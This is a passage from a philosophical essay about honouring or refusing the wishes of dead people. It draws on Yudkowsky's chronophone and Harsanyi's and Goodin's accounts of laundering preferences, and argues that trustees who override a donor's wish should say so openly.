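The chronophone's output doesn't depend on whether a belief is true. If you say that the Earth goes round the Sun, Archimedes hears that the Sun goes round the Earth. So an idealiser who tells the physician that bleeding doesn't cure fevers, merely because her textbook says so, would fail the test even though she is right. The test shows whether her way of reaching a conclusion could have corrected the errors of her own time. This matters more for values than for medicine, because she can't check values against outcomes such as patient deaths.

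One reader of the essay objected that there is no unique way to match present-day rationalisations with ancient ones, so nobody can say what the machine would transmit. The objection is fair if the machine is meant as a precise test. But Yudkowsky explained in *Chronophone Motivations* that he wanted people to ask which ways of thinking are worth following when they don't know where they will lead. Another reader had proposed teaching Archimedes decimal notation, but Yudkowsky replied that this would come out as the ordinary numerals of Syracuse. To send Archimedes something as new to him as decimal notation, the caller would have to offer an idea that isn't yet obvious today.

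Yudkowsky allows callers to transmit doubts about their own culture, but only doubts they really have. In the same way, an idealiser can ask whether her procedure has ever given her an answer she did not expect or want. If she idealises a planter, a bishop and a Sumerian priest, and they all end up agreeing with her friends, she has probably learned very little about them.

### Refusing a wish without rewriting it

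Some wishes may pass every check yet be abhorrent. A planter might hear all the arguments, in any order, and still want to keep his slaves. An idealiser can then keep looking for a version of him who would free them, or accept that he would not have changed his mind and refuse to carry out his wish.

Yudkowsky discusses Fred, who plans to kill a man he hates. He says he would not do the killing in any case, because he is a private citizen and needn't help people in ways that conflict with his own ethics. He treats whether the killing would count as *helping Fred* as a separate question. A trustee can likewise separate what the donor wanted from whether anyone should do it.

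John Harsanyi, an economist who defended utilitarianism, needed both kinds of answer. He would correct *mistaken* preferences, like the thirsty woman's for the poisoned water, and disregard *spurious* ones, such as a neurotic compulsion to keep washing one's hands or a taste that people have talked themselves into because it is fashionable. A trustee could easily abuse the spurious category, for example by deciding that a donor who endowed an opera house was only pretending to enjoy opera.

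Neither category covers a well-informed sadist who sincerely enjoys other people's pain. Harsanyi had a separate argument for excluding the sadist's preference for that pain, which Goodin (1995) quotes with approval in *Laundering preferences*, a chapter of his book *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy*. Harsanyi says we care about satisfying other people's preferences only out of human sympathy. He argues that sympathy can't oblige us to help somebody cause needless suffering, even if a very large number of sadists would enjoy it a great deal. Goodin notes that the exclusion applies to the preference and not to the person, so the sadist's other preferences, such as wanting a decent dinner, still count.

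This argument lets us refuse the sadist without misrepresenting what he wants, but it assumes that sympathy is our only reason to satisfy preferences. Someone who honours dead people's wishes because of a promise would need another reason to refuse, though few people think a promise to help with cruelty is binding.

Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, explains why adding up satisfaction is inadequate. He uses an example from the economist Amartya Sen that compares two cases. In one, the government gives some of a rich person's wealth to a poorer one. In the other, it lets the poorer person torture the richer one for pleasure. The poorer person gains the same amount of satisfaction in both cases, and the richer one loses the same amount, so the outcomes are equally good if only the amounts of satisfaction matter. Hare replied to cases like this that they don't arise in practice,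 since no actual Nazi hated Jews intensely enough for his satisfaction to outweigh their suffering. Chang answers that the hatred needn't be so intense, because with enough Nazis and few enough victims, the Nazis' combined satisfaction will outweigh the victims' suffering.

Chang's answer has even more force if the preferences of the dead count. More than 100 billion people have lived, and about 8 billion are alive now. Many past people felt strongly about who should marry whom and which religions to tolerate. If we gave their wishes full weight, the dead could outvote a small minority living today. Correcting false beliefs would remove some of the hostile wishes, but probably not all of them, so anyone who counts past preferences needs a rule for excluding malicious ones.

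### What laundering can remove

Goodin prefers to "launder" people's preferences before anyone adds them up. Societies normally deal with malicious preferences by giving people rights, which block certain results however many people want them. Goodin thinks this comes too late, because a government that counts a wish to degrade somebody has already disrespected that person, even if it then rejects the wish.

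Most of Goodin's reasons for disregarding a preference come from the person who holds it. People may have chosen in ignorance, or may wish they had different desires. They may want something that conflicts with their deeper plans, like the driver in Gerald Dworkin's example who won't wear a seat belt although everything else he wants depends on staying alive. They might also agree to give up their preferences about other people's lives if everyone else does the same. Goodin then adds Harsanyi's argument from sympathy.

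These reasons help a trustee only when the evidence supports them. A smoker who tried for years to stop has given his trustees grounds to set aside his craving. But Goodin also tries to show that even a sadist implicitly wants society to respect his victims. He borrows from the philosopher Jon Elster's reading of Hegel on masters and slaves. A master who regards his slave as an object gets no satisfaction from the slave's recognition, because only recognition from a fellow human being is worth having. Similarly, Goodin argues, a sadist enjoys humiliating a man more than kicking a dog because the man has a dignity that dogs lack. Goodin concludes that the sadist's own preference implies that public policy should acknowledge that dignity.

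This argument goes too far, because the sadist needs his victim to have dignity but wants to violate it. The same argument would imply that a planter who enjoyed being obeyed by human beings implicitly wanted the law to treat them as human beings, and an idealiser could then present emancipation as the planter's deepest wish. Harsanyi's argument reaches the right practical result without attributing to the planter a wish he would have rejected with contempt.

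Goodin describes Thai villagers who said beforehand how they would vote on public works, then often voted differently at the meeting, where the good of the community came to matter more to them. He thinks people have several sets of preferences and use different ones in different settings, not that they discover their true interests at such meetings. So an idealiser who finds a generous speech and a selfish letter by the same person can't assume that the speech shows who that person really was.

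### Saying openly that a wish is overridden

Trustees who refuse a wish should say so, mainly because other people can then argue about their reason. Anyone can debate "We won't run a school that turns away Black children", but if the trustees say "Girard would have been happy to admit them", nobody can ask him. Trustees may also override wishes less often if they have to state their reason than if they can describe the result as what the donor really wanted.

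Openly refusing to follow a dead person's wishes also preserves the evidence of what they wanted. If the trustees of Girard's school said that he would have welcomed integration, their successors might cite this supposed liberalism when deciding something else, such as how to teach religion. After a few such decisions, the trustees would be relying on views that their predecessors had invented.

The law can discourage honesty about a dead person's wishes. A judge who applies cy près has to find that the donor had a wider aim, so a judge who wants to save a useful charity has a reason to find one. A family may also prefer to hear that their grandfather would have changed his mind. But the living can be tactful about him without recording a false account of his wishes.

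Someone who refuses to carry out a dead person's wish must still decide what to do instead. If a court refuses to enforce a donor's condition that a park be segregated, it must choose between integrating the park and giving the land to the donor's heirs. The donor's other wishes can help with that choice, as long as nobody has reinterpreted them to make the refusal look unnecessary.

If the conservationist's grandchildren spoke openly, they would have to say that she wanted the rainforest and that they are refusing to carry out her wish because they think the suffering of the animals in it matters more. They could no longer claim that she would have changed her mind. Other people could then ask whether her wish belongs in the same category as a sadist's. It is hard to see why it would, since she wanted the frogs to survive and not to suffer. The grandchildren might still have a case for putting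 the animals first, but they would have to defend it as their own.

### Whether people who can't update should count for less

The reader who asked how the conservationist would have wanted others to idealise her preferences also proposed giving less weight to the views of past people. If a friend has strange beliefs and refuses to change them whatever the evidence, we trust his opinions less. The reader saw the dead as an extreme case of this, because they can't change their minds at all. He would still respect their preferences, but would discount their views in any moral compromise.

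The comparison is misleading, because the friend has seen the evidence and rejected it. The physician never saw a trial of bleeding, and might have given up the practice within a week if he had. Even when somebody does refuse to consider evidence, discounting their preferences isn't the only option. Yudkowsky imagines that Fred won't consider the possibility that the diamond is in box B, and won't discuss what should happen if he is wrong, but would still be indignant to find box A empty. Yudkowsky says that Fred's volition is muddled on this question, which makes it harder to know how to help him, but doesn't conclude that Fred should count for less.

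Discounting can also penalise people twice. Working out the physician's informed preference already involves correcting any medical beliefs we distrust. If we then halved the weight of that preference because his medicine was out of date, we would be penalising him again for an error we had already removed.

The proposal is more reasonable if it concerns only moral opinions, treated as evidence about what is right. Past people missed all the arguments that came after them, but living people have missed things too, including some old arguments that nobody reads any more. It would also be odd if the conservationist's opinion about forests became less reliable on the day she died, since neither the opinion nor her reasons for it had changed.

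A better reason to give the wishes of the dead less weight is that we often don't know what they were. If a trustee is 90 per cent sure what a living neighbour wants and 50 per cent sure what a dead donor would have wanted, the same effort is more likely to satisfy the neighbour. This discount reflects the trustee's ignorance rather than the donor's, so it should be smaller when there is good evidence of what the donor would have wanted.

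A widower's wish to be buried beside his wife is often strong, stays strong after slight idealisation, and is fairly easy to satisfy today. The conservationist's wish meets the first two conditions if she loved the species themselves, but keeping a rainforest standing costs much more than looking after a grave.
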